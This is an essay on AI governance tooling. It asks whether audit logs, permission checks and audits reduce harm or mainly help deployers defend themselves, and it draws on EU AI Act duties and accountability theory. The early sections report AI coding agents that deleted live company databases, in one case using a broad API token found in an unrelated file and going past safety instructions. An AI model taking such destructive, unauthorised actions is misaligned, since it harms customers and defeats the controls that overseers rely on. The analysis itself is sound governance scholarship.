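# Accountability and risk reduction in AI governance: whether audit and permission tools make AI decisions safer or only easier to defend

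## The claim and the tools it is about

AI governance tooling is the software and procedures that record, authorise, check or certify what an AI system does. Companies that use AI systems, called deployers in European law, buy it to stop harmful actions, to find out what happened after one, and to assure customers and regulators that somebody is in charge. Critics and some sellers of these tools say they protect a company's standing after a failure far more than they reduce the chance of one. The dispute has intensified with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software, because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone knows about it.

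### One deletion, told twice

In April 2026 PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, lost its live database to an AI coding agent. Willing (2026) reported the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It did this without a break-in, using a valid API token (a key that lets software send commands to other software) that it had found in an unrelated file. According to Techzine, the token was for a limited function but in practice gave broad rights over the company's infrastructure.

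The volume also held the recent backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours and lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms. It is a machine-written entry in an incident database and does not represent the organisation's official view. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account of its conduct.

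In a simplified version, the data is not recovered. A software firm stores the bookings of a car-rental business. One night, while cleaning up storage, the firm's AI agent deletes the rental business's records, using a key that authorizes it to do so. In the morning, customers arrive at the counter and nobody can find their reservations.

If the firm has no governance tools, it learns of the loss from an angry phone call. Its engineers spend days piecing events together from server logs and chat messages, and still cannot establish which instruction the agent was following, who had issued the key or whether anyone had looked at the command. When the customer's lawyer asks what precautions the firm took, it can offer only its employees' recollections.

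Suppose the same firm had the full set of tools. A log records the task, the key, the command and the time to the second. An engineer approved the agent's request to "remove unused volumes", and in the spring an outside auditor certified that the firm controls what its agents can do with customer data. The bookings are still lost, and the people at the counter still have no car. But the firm can survive the failure, because it can explain the event within the hour, name the person who approved the request, produce the certificate and argue that it behaved as a careful company would.

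The second version of the story is loaded because it assumes that the engineer approves. He could just as easily have noticed that the volume belonged to a customer and refused, and then the tooling would have saved the bookings. An invented example can show that it is possible to strengthen the company's position without reducing the harm. Evidence is needed to show how often this happens, and the answer may differ between tools.

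Some measures reduce harm but produce little that would help in a dispute. After an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data in July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improvements to rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025). Separating the databases keeps mistakes away from customers' data, and rollback makes them easier to undo. When another agent wiped the database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, its cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The working backup helped the platform's users more than even a perfect record of the deletion could have.

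### What the tools produce, and when they act

An audit trail is a stored record of a system's inputs, actions, checks and approvals that people can use to reconstruct events. Software writes it while the system runs, and people mostly read it afterwards as evidence. The trail alone cannot stop a deletion in progress, but a monitoring program that reads the entries as they arrive can raise an alarm.

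The value of such evidence is clearest when the public lacks it. The finished season of a Swedish television show, *The Challenge*, disappeared from a production server weeks before broadcast. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". TV4 has kept the details private, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right. A published log might settle the question, though it would not restore the edit.

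A permission system checks an action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, adds that the software can also let the task continue in a reduced form, for instance by masking fields or removing a tool. In its example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the assistant retrieves some documents that the employee isn't cleared to see. A log would show the breach the next day, whereas a permission system could drop those documents before the assistant writes its answer.

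For that to work, ISACA says, the company needs a decision point, where software determines whether the action may proceed, and an enforcement point, which sits in the path of the action and can stop it. According to ISACA, many companies have only the decision point, so their software scores a step as risky and the step goes ahead anyway. The article cites no survey showing how many companies this describes, but the distinction is sound and the PocketOS case illustrates it. The Russian news site RIAMO, in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, reports that the agent went past its safety instructions, and quotes Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the firm Git in Sky, as saying that a ban which exists only in the conversation with a model restricts nothing. The agent can still delete whatever its key allows it to delete.

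Permission systems also record each approval in the audit trail, with the approver's name and the time. The same prompt can therefore prevent harm, if the person reads it and refuses, or merely document who accepted the risk.

An audit is an assessment of a system or an organisation against stated expectations, made by someone other than its operator. It takes place before the system goes into use or at intervals afterwards, and produces a report or a certificate. It usually examines the controls rather than individual actions. The EU's AI Act has a related procedure, the conformity assessment, which the definition reproduced in *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. In some cases the provider may carry out this assessment itself, and then it is not strictly an audit. In the example,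 the auditor is not present when the deletion happens. The certificate can affect the outcome only through something the firm changed to earn it, such as narrowing the key's rights, and only if that change is still in place months later.

### Three strengths of the claim

People can mean quite different things when they say these tools serve accountability (roughly, having to answer to others for what one did) rather than safety.

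The mildest version, the no-guarantee claim, is that the tools do not guarantee prevention. One failure at a company with working tools is enough to establish it, and hardly anyone denies it.

The stronger claim, about defensibility, is that the tools *mainly* improve the deployer's position after a failure. Defensibility here means the deployer's ability to show afterward that it acted as others expected. Because of the word "mainly", the claim is a comparison between the tools' effect on harm and their effect on the consequences of that harm for the deployer.

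The most serious version of the claim is that the tools make harm more likely by creating false assurance. People become more confident in the system than the evidence warrants, so they give it more to do or watch it less closely.

An invented example shows how much the no-guarantee claim and the defensibility claim differ. Suppose a firm's agents cause 40 destructive deletions a year without any tooling. If a permission system stops 36 of them, the no-guarantee claim is true because four still get through, but the number of losses has fallen by 90 per cent. If the system stops only 2, and good records halve what the firm pays out over the other 38, the defensibility claim describes the firm well. Someone who saw only one deletion and its log could not tell the two cases apart. They would need the number of failures and the cost to the firm, each with and without the tool.

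Detecting false assurance requires another kind of evidence, because it works through the deployer's behaviour. Suppose a firm's agents attempt 40 deletions on live data and all succeed. A tool that stops half of all destructive commands would cut the losses to 20 on the same workload. But if the firm, reassured by the tool, gives its agents four times as much work, they attempt 160 deletions and 80 succeed, twice as many as before. The expansion accounts for 60 of those 80. To tell how much of the expansion the tool caused, we would need to know how much work the firm would have given its agents without it, which no incident log records.

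The most serious version does not depend on the middle one either. A firm may trust a certificate that no court or customer takes seriously. Harm then increases, and the certificate does not help the firm defend itself.

Incident counts do little to settle these questions. The security company Cyera, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO, Cyera's researchers went through 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, found 344 that concerned companies, and recorded 65 cases of real damage from deleted data. These figures show that the opening example is not an isolated case. But they do not include the total number of agents in use, and RIAMO's summary does not compare firms that have governance tools with firms that do not. Cyera also estimates that compulsory human confirmation of irreversible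 actions would have prevented most of the 344. This is some evidence against the defensibility claim, at least for permission systems, but Cyera sells controls for agents and made the estimate after the fact. The estimate also assumes that the person confirming would have read the request, and people who see many such requests often stop reading them.

Critics tend not to separate the versions of the claim. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* argues that companies deploy unstable systems that work too fast for people to keep up. The industry, it says, treats this as a shortage of oversight instead of a defect in the systems, and sells automated governance platforms built on the same kind of model. The existence of the platform then serves as proof of responsible deployment. The piece is a community post on Futurium, a platform that the EU hosts, and does not state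 the Commission's view. If this account is accurate, it supports the defensibility claim. It supports the claim of more harm only if companies would otherwise have deployed less, or more carefully, which is plausible but needs to be shown.

### How sellers and the professions put it

The vendor TorkNetwork states the defensibility claim almost in those words in *AI Governance Is a Seatbelt, Not Invincibility*, which tells prospective customers that governance provides "not prevention, but proof". Its product scans what goes into and comes out of an AI system and issues a tamper-evident receipt for every check. In the post's example, a company without logs can only say "We had no idea" after an incident, while another says "We caught it in 200 milliseconds" and has the receipt. TorkNetwork writes that the difference is whether the company can prove that its systems were running and that it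 responded properly, not whether the incident happened.

In the example, however, the second company's software removed sensitive data before the AI model received it, which prevents at least part of the harm. Elsewhere the post says the product "will catch most of them" and describes governance as "risk reduction, not risk elimination". Overall, it promises partial prevention and complete records. A buyer can check the promise of records by looking for a receipt. The promise of prevention comes with figures such as "95%+" but no test results, although TorkNetwork advises buyers to demand false negative rates (the share of violations a product misses) from their vendors.

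TorkNetwork sells the product and benefits from making modest claims, so its slogan deserves no extra weight as an admission against interest. According to the post, modest claims sell better because customers who expect some failures complain less and stay longer. Proof is also what a seller can most reliably deliver.

ISACA, a professional association, makes a more demanding version of the claim in a 2026 article that distinguishes good, great and defensible governance. Good governance has policies, defined roles, risk assessments and periodic monitoring, and it "reduces risk". Great governance keeps all this running continuously, with a current inventory of systems and controls matched to their risks. Defensible governance means that the organisation can prove it. ISACA tests this by picking one AI decision and requiring evidence of the system version, the inputs, who approved the use,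 which controls applied and who owned the outcome. It suggests that many organisations can produce the policy and the inventory but cannot show that either made a difference when the decision was made.

Under this scheme, a company can reduce risk and still be hard to defend. Being defensible without reducing risk is supposed to be difficult, because ISACA requires evidence, recorded at the time, that a control operates in practice. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that defensibility is mere paperwork, but a control can operate without being useful. An approval step that runs every night produces excellent evidence of operation even if the engineer has never refused anything. ISACA does also call for assurance that controls perform as intended, and a company's defensibility is informative about harm only if its evidence shows that they do.

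### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate articles on reducing risk, keeping logs and human oversight, so keeping records does not replace the duty to reduce risk. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, sets out the duty to reduce risk. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and eliminate or reduce them by design as far as technically feasible. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. Testing must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance. The provider must also document the whole process, so even this article produces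 records that could help in a later dispute.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The logs should also help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and support monitoring after it has reached the market. However, a system that accurately logged an unacceptable risk would meet Article 12 while still breaching Article 9.

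Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight aims to "prevent or minimise" risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The approval in the opening example would be a poor example of such oversight if the engineer could not see whose data the volume held.

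None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. The law firm Orrick describes the delay in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. The regulation cites as reasons that technical standards were late and that national authorities and assessment bodies were slow to be set up. A coding agent that tidies a booking database probably belongs to neither group. Systems in these groups that are already on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their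 design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

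## How accountability differs from risk reduction

The AI Act can put record-keeping and risk reduction in separate articles because accountability is a relation between parties, while risk is an amount of expected harm. A tool may strengthen accountability without reducing risk, or the reverse.

### Accountability as a relation

Writers on algorithmic accountability usually start from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens, a professor of public administration, thought that people used "accountability" for almost any good quality in a government, and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person,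 such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

In the case of the software firm whose AI agent deleted a car-rental business's bookings, the firm is the actor, and the rental business, or a court hearing its claim, is the forum. The firm must first tell the forum what the agent did, when, and under which procedures. Bovens requires that the information go to a particular forum and that the actor feel obliged to give it, and a press release about the incident meets neither condition.

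After a failure, the forum also wants an explanation. A log that records the agent's delete command at 2:14 a.m. cannot show why the firm had given a cleanup agent access to customers' data, unless somebody wrote the reason down at the time.

The forum must then be able to question the account it receives. The rental company's lawyer might also ask for last month's logs, to see whether engineers had been approving such commands without looking at them. If the firm chooses which records to release and takes no further questions, it has given the lawyer information but has not been held to account. For the same reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. Publishing records helps a forum, but it does not ensure that any forum examines them.

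Judgement requires a standard. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on large language models, lists five elements of accountability (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats accountability as absent if any is missing. For AI agents, standards are the least settled of the five. A court may have the complete log of the deletion but no agreed standard for what a careful firm lets an agent delete.

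Finally, the actor may face consequences. These can be fines, compensation, a lost contract or bad publicity, or a reward if the forum approves. Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, so a company that explains itself well and is not punished has still been accountable. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but may still get a complainant compensated.

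AI makes it harder to identify the actor, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The deletion involved a model developer, the maker of the agent, a cloud provider, the software firm and an engineer who clicked "approve". A forum can hold accountable the organisation, its head, any member of it, or each person in proportion to their contribution. A forum that has an approval log tends to focus on the engineer, because his name is in it. Bovens finds individual accountability the fairest of the four approaches, but only because the forum then judges people by their actual contribution instead of their formal position. An engineer who approved "remove unused volumes" without being able to see whose data was on them contributed less than a reader of the log would assume.

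The definition also does not guarantee that the forum includes the people affected. The customers at the rental counter have no contract with the software firm and have probably never heard of it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues on moral grounds that people who suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines what happens when such people claim that place by demanding explanations or remedies. Those in charge may comply, offer a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse. A company can therefore be fully accountable to its clients while being hardly accountable to the people its system harms.

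Bovens's definition does not mention reducing harm. He also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, financial incentives and other ways of directing conduct in advance. On this view, a permission system that blocks a delete command is control without accountability, because it works without anyone explaining anything to a forum. Yet Bovens adds that accountability is partly about prevention, because actors foresee a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct to it. This causal claim may be true of one company and false of another, but the definition holds in both cases.

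### From information to consequences

Governance tools mostly supply information. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) writes that audits do not guarantee accountability, because forums have to understand, use and apply the results. He thinks audits can also help organisations reduce risk, but that too requires someone to act on the auditor's findings.

Logs depend on other people in the same way. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) observe in *Accountability Capture* that, under Bovens's model, almost any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. They distinguish records *from* a system, which show how it ran, from records *about* it, which cover how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The delete command is a record from the system, while the memo in which somebody decided to give the agent that key is a record about it. A court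 judging the firm's conduct would probably learn more from the memo, which logging software does not produce.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, draws accountability as a Markov chain, a diagram of states in which each step to the next has a certain probability. Someone delegates a task to an AI system, a forum requests an explanation, the responsible party responds, the two sides debate, the forum judges, and a sanction may follow. Kun gives no figures, but invented ones show why the later steps matter. Suppose a forum requests an explanation for 50 out of 100 failures, gets a usable answer in 60 per cent of those cases (30), and reaches a judgement in half of the cases it has answers for (15), and the company faces a consequence in 40 per cent of the cases judged (6). A much better log might raise the share of usable answers from 60 to 90 per cent. The company would then face consequences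 in 9 cases and still face none in the other 91.

Kun adds a final state to the chain, in which somebody updates the AI. He says discussions of accountability usually omit this step. He sees better future behaviour as the purpose of the whole process, and rewards and punishments only as means to it. But a company can pay a fine and leave the agent's key unchanged. For the next customers at the rental counter, the update matters most because a fine alone does not protect their bookings.

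A good record can also hurt the company that keeps it. Diakopoulos notes that better audit evidence leaves the company less room to dispute what the findings mean for it. If the software firm's log shows three earlier near-misses that nobody followed up, the firm is more accountable but its conduct is harder to defend. Sellers of governance tools tend to describe the case in which the record shows that everyone did their job. Whether the record helps or hurts a buyer depends mostly on how the buyer behaved before the failure.

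### Risk, exposure and the choice between two tools

The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. The usual method is to multiply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), using "risk" to mean this product entered risk analysis with a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical usage in many disciplines.

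If a failure has probability *p* in a given year and does harm *L* to the affected people, the risk is *pL*. The deployer bears only a share *b* of that harm, through compensation, fines, refunds and lost business, so its exposure, meaning its own expected cost, is *pbL*. The accounting scholar Michael Power makes a similar distinction between primary and secondary risk.

Suppose the software firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that would do $10 million of harm, and the firm would bear 60 per cent of that cost. The risk is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. The firm's exposure is 60 per cent of that, or $120,000 a year.

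Two vendors each offer the firm a tool. Tool A blocks dangerous commands and halves the probability of a failure. Tool B produces excellent evidence of the firm's diligence, so courts and customers blame the firm less, and *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| | *p* | *b* | Risk (*pL*) | Exposure (*pbL*) | Firm's cost if the failure happens (*bL*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2% | 0.6 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $6 million |
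| Tool A | 1% | 0.6 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Tool B | 2% | 0.2 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $2 million |

If both tools have the same price, a firm that counts only its own costs will buy Tool B, which saves it $80,000 a year, rather than Tool A, which saves it $60,000. The firm need not be cynical to choose this way, since both vendors can truthfully promise to reduce "the cost of AI failures". Counting only its own costs can also lead the firm to a wasteful choice. Tool A prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so at a price of $70,000 a year it is worth buying when everyone's costs are counted, but the firm would turn it down because it receives only $60,000 of the benefit.

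Cutting either *p* or *b* by some fraction reduces the firm's exposure by the same fraction, so the firm prefers the tool that makes the larger cut. Tool B cuts *b* by two-thirds, so Tool A would have to prevent more than two-thirds of all failures for the firm to prefer it. Only a cut in *p* reduces the harm to the people affected.

Tool B can leave the people affected worse off than having no tool. Suppose everything the firm loses from harmful decisions is paid to them as compensation. With no tool, they bear $80,000 of uncompensated expected harm a year. Tool A reduces this to $40,000, and Tool B raises it to $160,000. In practice, some of the firm's losses are fines and departing customers, which compensate nobody, so the shift is smaller than these figures. Tool B also reduces what the firm would gain from buying Tool A later.

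Real products combine accountability and risk reduction. TorkNetwork describes its governance software as three layers: detection, evidence and response. Scanning lowers *p* by removing identity numbers before the model receives them. A switch that turns off the AI's replies within seconds lowers *L*, because fewer people get the wrong answer. The stored receipts mainly lower *b*. Customers pay for all of this together, so they cannot tell from the price how much goes towards preventing harm.

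The customer cannot easily tell from experience either. With a 2 per cent chance of failure a year, a firm has a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. With Tool A, the chance is 95 per cent. Five years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the tool works, whereas the firm can count Tool B's receipts on the first day. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, describe the same problem in workplace safety. They separate "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that because the safety of work is so hard to demonstrate, organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. Their model is theoretical and covers organisations in general, so it does not measure how often this happens with AI, but the arithmetic above is a reason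 to expect it there too.

### What the model leaves out

Some harms, such as a false arrest or a death, have no sensible price. A firm can still assign them a sum of money, as courts do when they award damages, but the sum it chooses then decides whether a tool seems worth buying. If the firm values a wrongful dismissal at a month's salary, a tool that prevents wrongful dismissals will look too expensive.

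Multiplying *p* by *L* also hides how harm is spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so the second counts as the smaller risk. Many people would still rather avoid the chance of fifty deaths, and they aren't obviously wrong. Exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death also counts as a smaller risk than exposing a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. An AI system that concentrates its errors on a small group can therefore have a low *pL*.

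The entry also points out that it matters morally who causes a risk, with what intentions, and whether the people exposed to it agreed. Neither *p* nor *L* includes these factors. *p* is also often a guess. Engineers can treat the probability as known for a mechanical part with decades of recorded failures, but for a new type of component they depend on expert estimates that need constant revision. AI agents are much more like the new component.

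The three quantities also influence one another. A log may lower *p* if engineers learn from it, and a firm may be more careful if it expects to pay for harm. *b* can also exceed 1. A chatbot's obscene reply may do little harm to the customer who sees it but much more to the company through bad publicity. Exposure then exceeds risk, and the company may spend more on preventing embarrassment than on preventing injury. The example with Tools A and B therefore proves only that a deployer can have good financial reasons to choose the tool that prevents nothing.

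### A test for risk reduction

A tool reduces risk if affected people suffer less harm, or suffer it less often, than they would without it. This counterfactual test does not include the deployer's costs.

TorkNetwork compares governance to a seatbelt, which does not prevent crashes but can make a fatal one survivable. A seatbelt reduces risk by making crashes less severe, even though they remain just as likely. The slogan that governance offers "not prevention, but proof" therefore doesn't fit the comparison very well, because a seatbelt prevents many injuries and proves nothing. A seatbelt also protects the person in the crash, whereas a log that a company keeps for its own defence protects the company. Parts of TorkNetwork's product do resemble a seatbelt, such as the switch that stops a misbehaving chatbot before it reaches more customers, but the receipts do not.

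After a crash, a flight recorder can save passengers on later flights if investigators find the cause and someone changes the aircraft, the training or the rules, but it does nothing for the passengers who were on board. Whether it reduces risk therefore depends on whose harm counts and over how long a period. Car airbags show how studying accidents can prevent later injuries. Before airbags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested them in laboratories with dummies of many sizes, but the bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers then studied real accidents and substantially reduced both the number and the severity of these injuries. An AI audit trail likewise reduces risk only if somebody reads it and changes the system.

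Rollback lowers *L* without preventing the deletion, so the customers at the counter may wait an hour instead of losing their reservations. But it may fail together with the thing it protects, and safety engineers want barriers to be independent of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire can destroy them together. PocketOS had the same problem, since its recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Rollback also cannot recall a leaked document or a payment that has already left the bank. Engineers generally prefer to remove the hazard, which here would mean giving the agent no key to customers' data.

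Liability insurance moves the cost of a failure from the deployer to the insurer. By itself it lowers *b* and leaves *p* and *L* unchanged, so it fails the test. However, an insurer may refuse cover unless the firm separates its databases, in which case the insurance leads to a real reduction in risk, although it is the separation that prevents harm. Insurance can also benefit victims by paying them when a bankrupt firm could not, but it seems better to count harm before compensation, because otherwise paying a family after a death would count as partly preventing the death.

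A signed consent form usually fails this test too. Patients who agree to let an AI system read their scans get the same diagnoses they would have without the form, while the hospital gets a better position in court. The form reduces risk only if some patients read it and then decline or ask for a second opinion. It may still matter morally, because imposing a risk on someone who has accepted it differs from imposing it on someone who hasn't. The test does not measure this, so a tool that fails it may still be worth having.

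The hard part of the test is deciding what would have happened without the tool. For Tool A, the natural comparison is the same firm running the same agent with no filter. But Rae and Provan argue that organisations that did no safety work could not convince others they were doing enough, and so could not carry on their core business. If a hospital would never have bought a diagnostic system without a certificate, the proper comparison is between the system's errors and those of the doctors who would otherwise have read the scans. Nobody can tell by inspecting the certificate whether it reduced harm or increased it.

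### Survivable for whom

In TorkNetwork's comparison, "survivable" means that the driver survives. The post then turns to what counts as "defensible", where the survivor is the company facing a regulator or a lawyer. Readers can easily carry the reassuring sense of "survivable" over from the driver to the company.

Whether the person harmed can recover from a failure depends on *L* and on any compensation. Whether the organisation survives it depends on *bL*, the bill after a single failure, and on how large a bill the organisation can pay. Suppose the software firm has reserves of $4 million. Without any tool, a failure costs it $6 million and ruins it. Tool A halves the chance of failure but leaves the bill at $6 million. Tool B cuts the bill to $2 million, so the firm stays in business. A cautious owner might therefore choose Tool B even if Tool A saved more on average, because a failure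 under Tool A would still bankrupt the firm.

An organization's survival may not depend on how much harm it causes. A large hospital group may withstand a misdiagnosis that kills a patient, while a small firm may collapse over a data leak that most of its customers forget within a week. Whether the responsible manager keeps his job may depend on little more than whether his name is on the approval.

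### Accountable or not, safe or not

If accountability and low risk are separate, every combination of the two should be possible, and there are AI examples close to each. "Safe" here means that the expected harm is low, since no system has zero risk.

The hiring company pymetrics comes closest to being both accountable and safe. Kun presents it as a case of accountability done well. The company built algorithms that screened job applicants for its clients, and tested each one against the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, if half of the applicants in the most successful group get through, at least 40 per cent of every other group must too. In 2020 outside researchers audited the company with its cooperation. They checked whether it had implemented the test correctly, whether demographic data had entered the training, and whether an attacker or a careless employee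 could produce an unfair model. The company passed, subject to stated limitations. If the audit had found problems, the company would have had 30 days to address them before publication.

This accountability was rather weak, since publication was the only sanction and Kun's diagram of the audit omits the debate stage. The safety is also limited, because passing the four-fifths rule is evidence against one kind of discrimination but doesn't show how many good candidates the software rejected across all groups.

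A company can also be accountable and still unsafe. Kun mentions the fine that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office imposed on TikTok in 2023 for improper use of children's data. TikTok was the actor, the regulator was a forum with legal powers, and the fine was the consequence, but it came after the company had misused the data. The case is an imperfect example for AI because the fine concerned the handling of data more than any decision by an algorithm. The software firm would be a better example if it kept complete logs, answered every question from its clients and paid the agreed penalty, while its agents still deleted bookings every few months.

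Spam filters are mostly safe without being accountable. Few people know who makes their email filter, and hardly anyone has ever demanded an explanation of its decisions. In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters among the AI applications that present no particular risks and face few or no rules under the AI Act. A filter can still cause harm, for example by hiding a job offer. The list covers whole types of product, including customer service chatbots, and does not establish that each system is safe.

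Kun's example of a system that was neither accountable nor safe comes from the Houston Independent School District. To hold its teachers accountable, the district used a proprietary algorithm that scored them by their pupils' progress on standardised tests, and it used the scores in decisions on dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at a score. Kun does not report how many scores were wrong, and this would have been hard for anyone to find out without an explanation of the scores. About ten years later, the teachers won in court and the district stopped using the algorithm, so the court case that gave them a hearing also ended the harm.

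## Why organisations manage blame as well as harm

The software firm had a financial reason to prefer Tool B, which reduces what the firm pays after a failure but not the number of failures. Organisations that have never done this calculation often behave the same way. Researchers who study auditing attribute this to fear of blame. Researchers who study workplace safety add that organisations can rarely measure how safe they are, so they collect evidence of their efforts instead. The two explanations call for different remedies, because removing the blame would not make safety easier to measure.

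### Primary and secondary risk

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of the people who rely on them. The term "audit risk" first covered the ways the accounts could be wrong and the audit could fail to notice. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) describes how auditors came to include the danger that a bad audit would lose them money or damage their reputation. In Power's terms, the primary risk is that the accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor suffers losses. Professions, insurers and governments also face a primary risk, the harm they are responsible for handling for others, and a secondary risk, the blame or loss that may fall on themselves. These correspond roughly to risk and exposure in the example with the two tools.

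Power thinks that each organisation, and each person in it, has good reason to spend time on secondary risk, but that these choices together cause trouble. He mentions new British money-laundering regulations, which the press expected to produce a wave of "defensive" reports from accountants and lawyers to the National Criminal Intelligence Service. An accountant risks serious trouble by keeping quiet about a launderer but loses very little by reporting an innocent client.

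As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators can examine 100 reports a month. If accountants report only strong suspicions, they send 100 reports, 20 of them about real launderers, and the investigators find all 20. If accountants report anything odd, they send 1,000 reports, 25 of them about real launderers. Investigators who cannot tell which reports are good will examine 100 at random and find two or three launderers on average. The extra reporting makes the accountants safer from blame but lets most of the launderers get away.

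Power's other everyday example is the student reference. University teachers have learned to write references that nobody could complain about, but these give employers very little information. Employers then pay "employment risk management" consultants for the information a frank reference would have contained.

Power argues that when control systems also allocate responsibility, people inside organisations start protecting themselves from blame. As procedures become more detailed, employees worry more about being seen to break them, which distracts them from the harm the procedures are meant to prevent. Professionals withhold their opinions or give them in coded language with disclaimers. A small design choice could give an AI system the same effect. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software demands a written reason from any doctor who overrides it, but none from a doctor who agrees. A doctor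 who wrongly overrides the software has created a record that can be used against her, whereas one who wrongly agrees can point to the software. Some doctors will therefore keep their doubts to themselves, even though the hospital introduced the rule to make them think carefully.

Managing secondary risk can conflict with reducing harm. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, at sea. According to Power, calculations showed that this was the least environmentally harmful option, but Shell had failed to explain it to the public and lost money when people boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany. A company that wants to avoid a similar boycott might choose a more harmful option that looks better to the public.

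Power's evidence is weak for so large a claim. He begins with a review of old accountancy magazines that he calls "impressionistic", and he gives no figures for how much time organisations spend defending themselves. The wave of defensive reports was still a forecast when he spoke. His examples make the mechanism believable but do not show how common it is.

He also concedes that the distinction can look artificial for organisations whose assets are mostly intangible. A firm that depends on its reputation protects its main asset when it manages secondary risk, so the two risks coincide. He adds that they may still diverge for individual employees, for whom blame can have serious consequences. The overlap should apply to some AI companies, since a vendor known for unsafe agents will lose customers. But concern for reputation protects the people affected only if the public learns of the harm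 and traces it to the company. If a job applicant never finds out that software rejected her application, for example, the rejection won't damage anyone's reputation.

Power does not expect organisations to solve the problem one at a time, because none of them gains by lowering its defences first. He doubts that changing auditors' liability would do much either, since defensive habits have become part of how organisations work. Within organisations, he thinks risk managers should be able to challenge the control system itself, and staff should be able to discuss failures without fear of blame. The larger part of his remedy is political, and would require the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong and to reserve punishment for "outright rogues". The industry article *Is risk management dangerous?* quotes his book's call for "proportionality of response" to honest and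 reasonable decisions that prove mistaken. Power calls his suggestions idealistic and incomplete.

Despite Power's criticism of paper trails, the remedy would still require records, because a court deciding whether a judgement was reasonable needs to know what the person could see at the time. A log of what the approval request displayed could show that the software firm's engineer was not at fault and that the problem lay in the design of the prompt, which the firm can fix.

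### Safety work without fear of blame

Rae and Provan distinguish the activities of managing safety from the prevention of injury, and their explanation does not depend on anyone trying to escape blame. They see safety work as mainly a performance through which an organisation satisfies itself and others that it is doing enough. It may also prevent injuries, but that is only part of its purpose.

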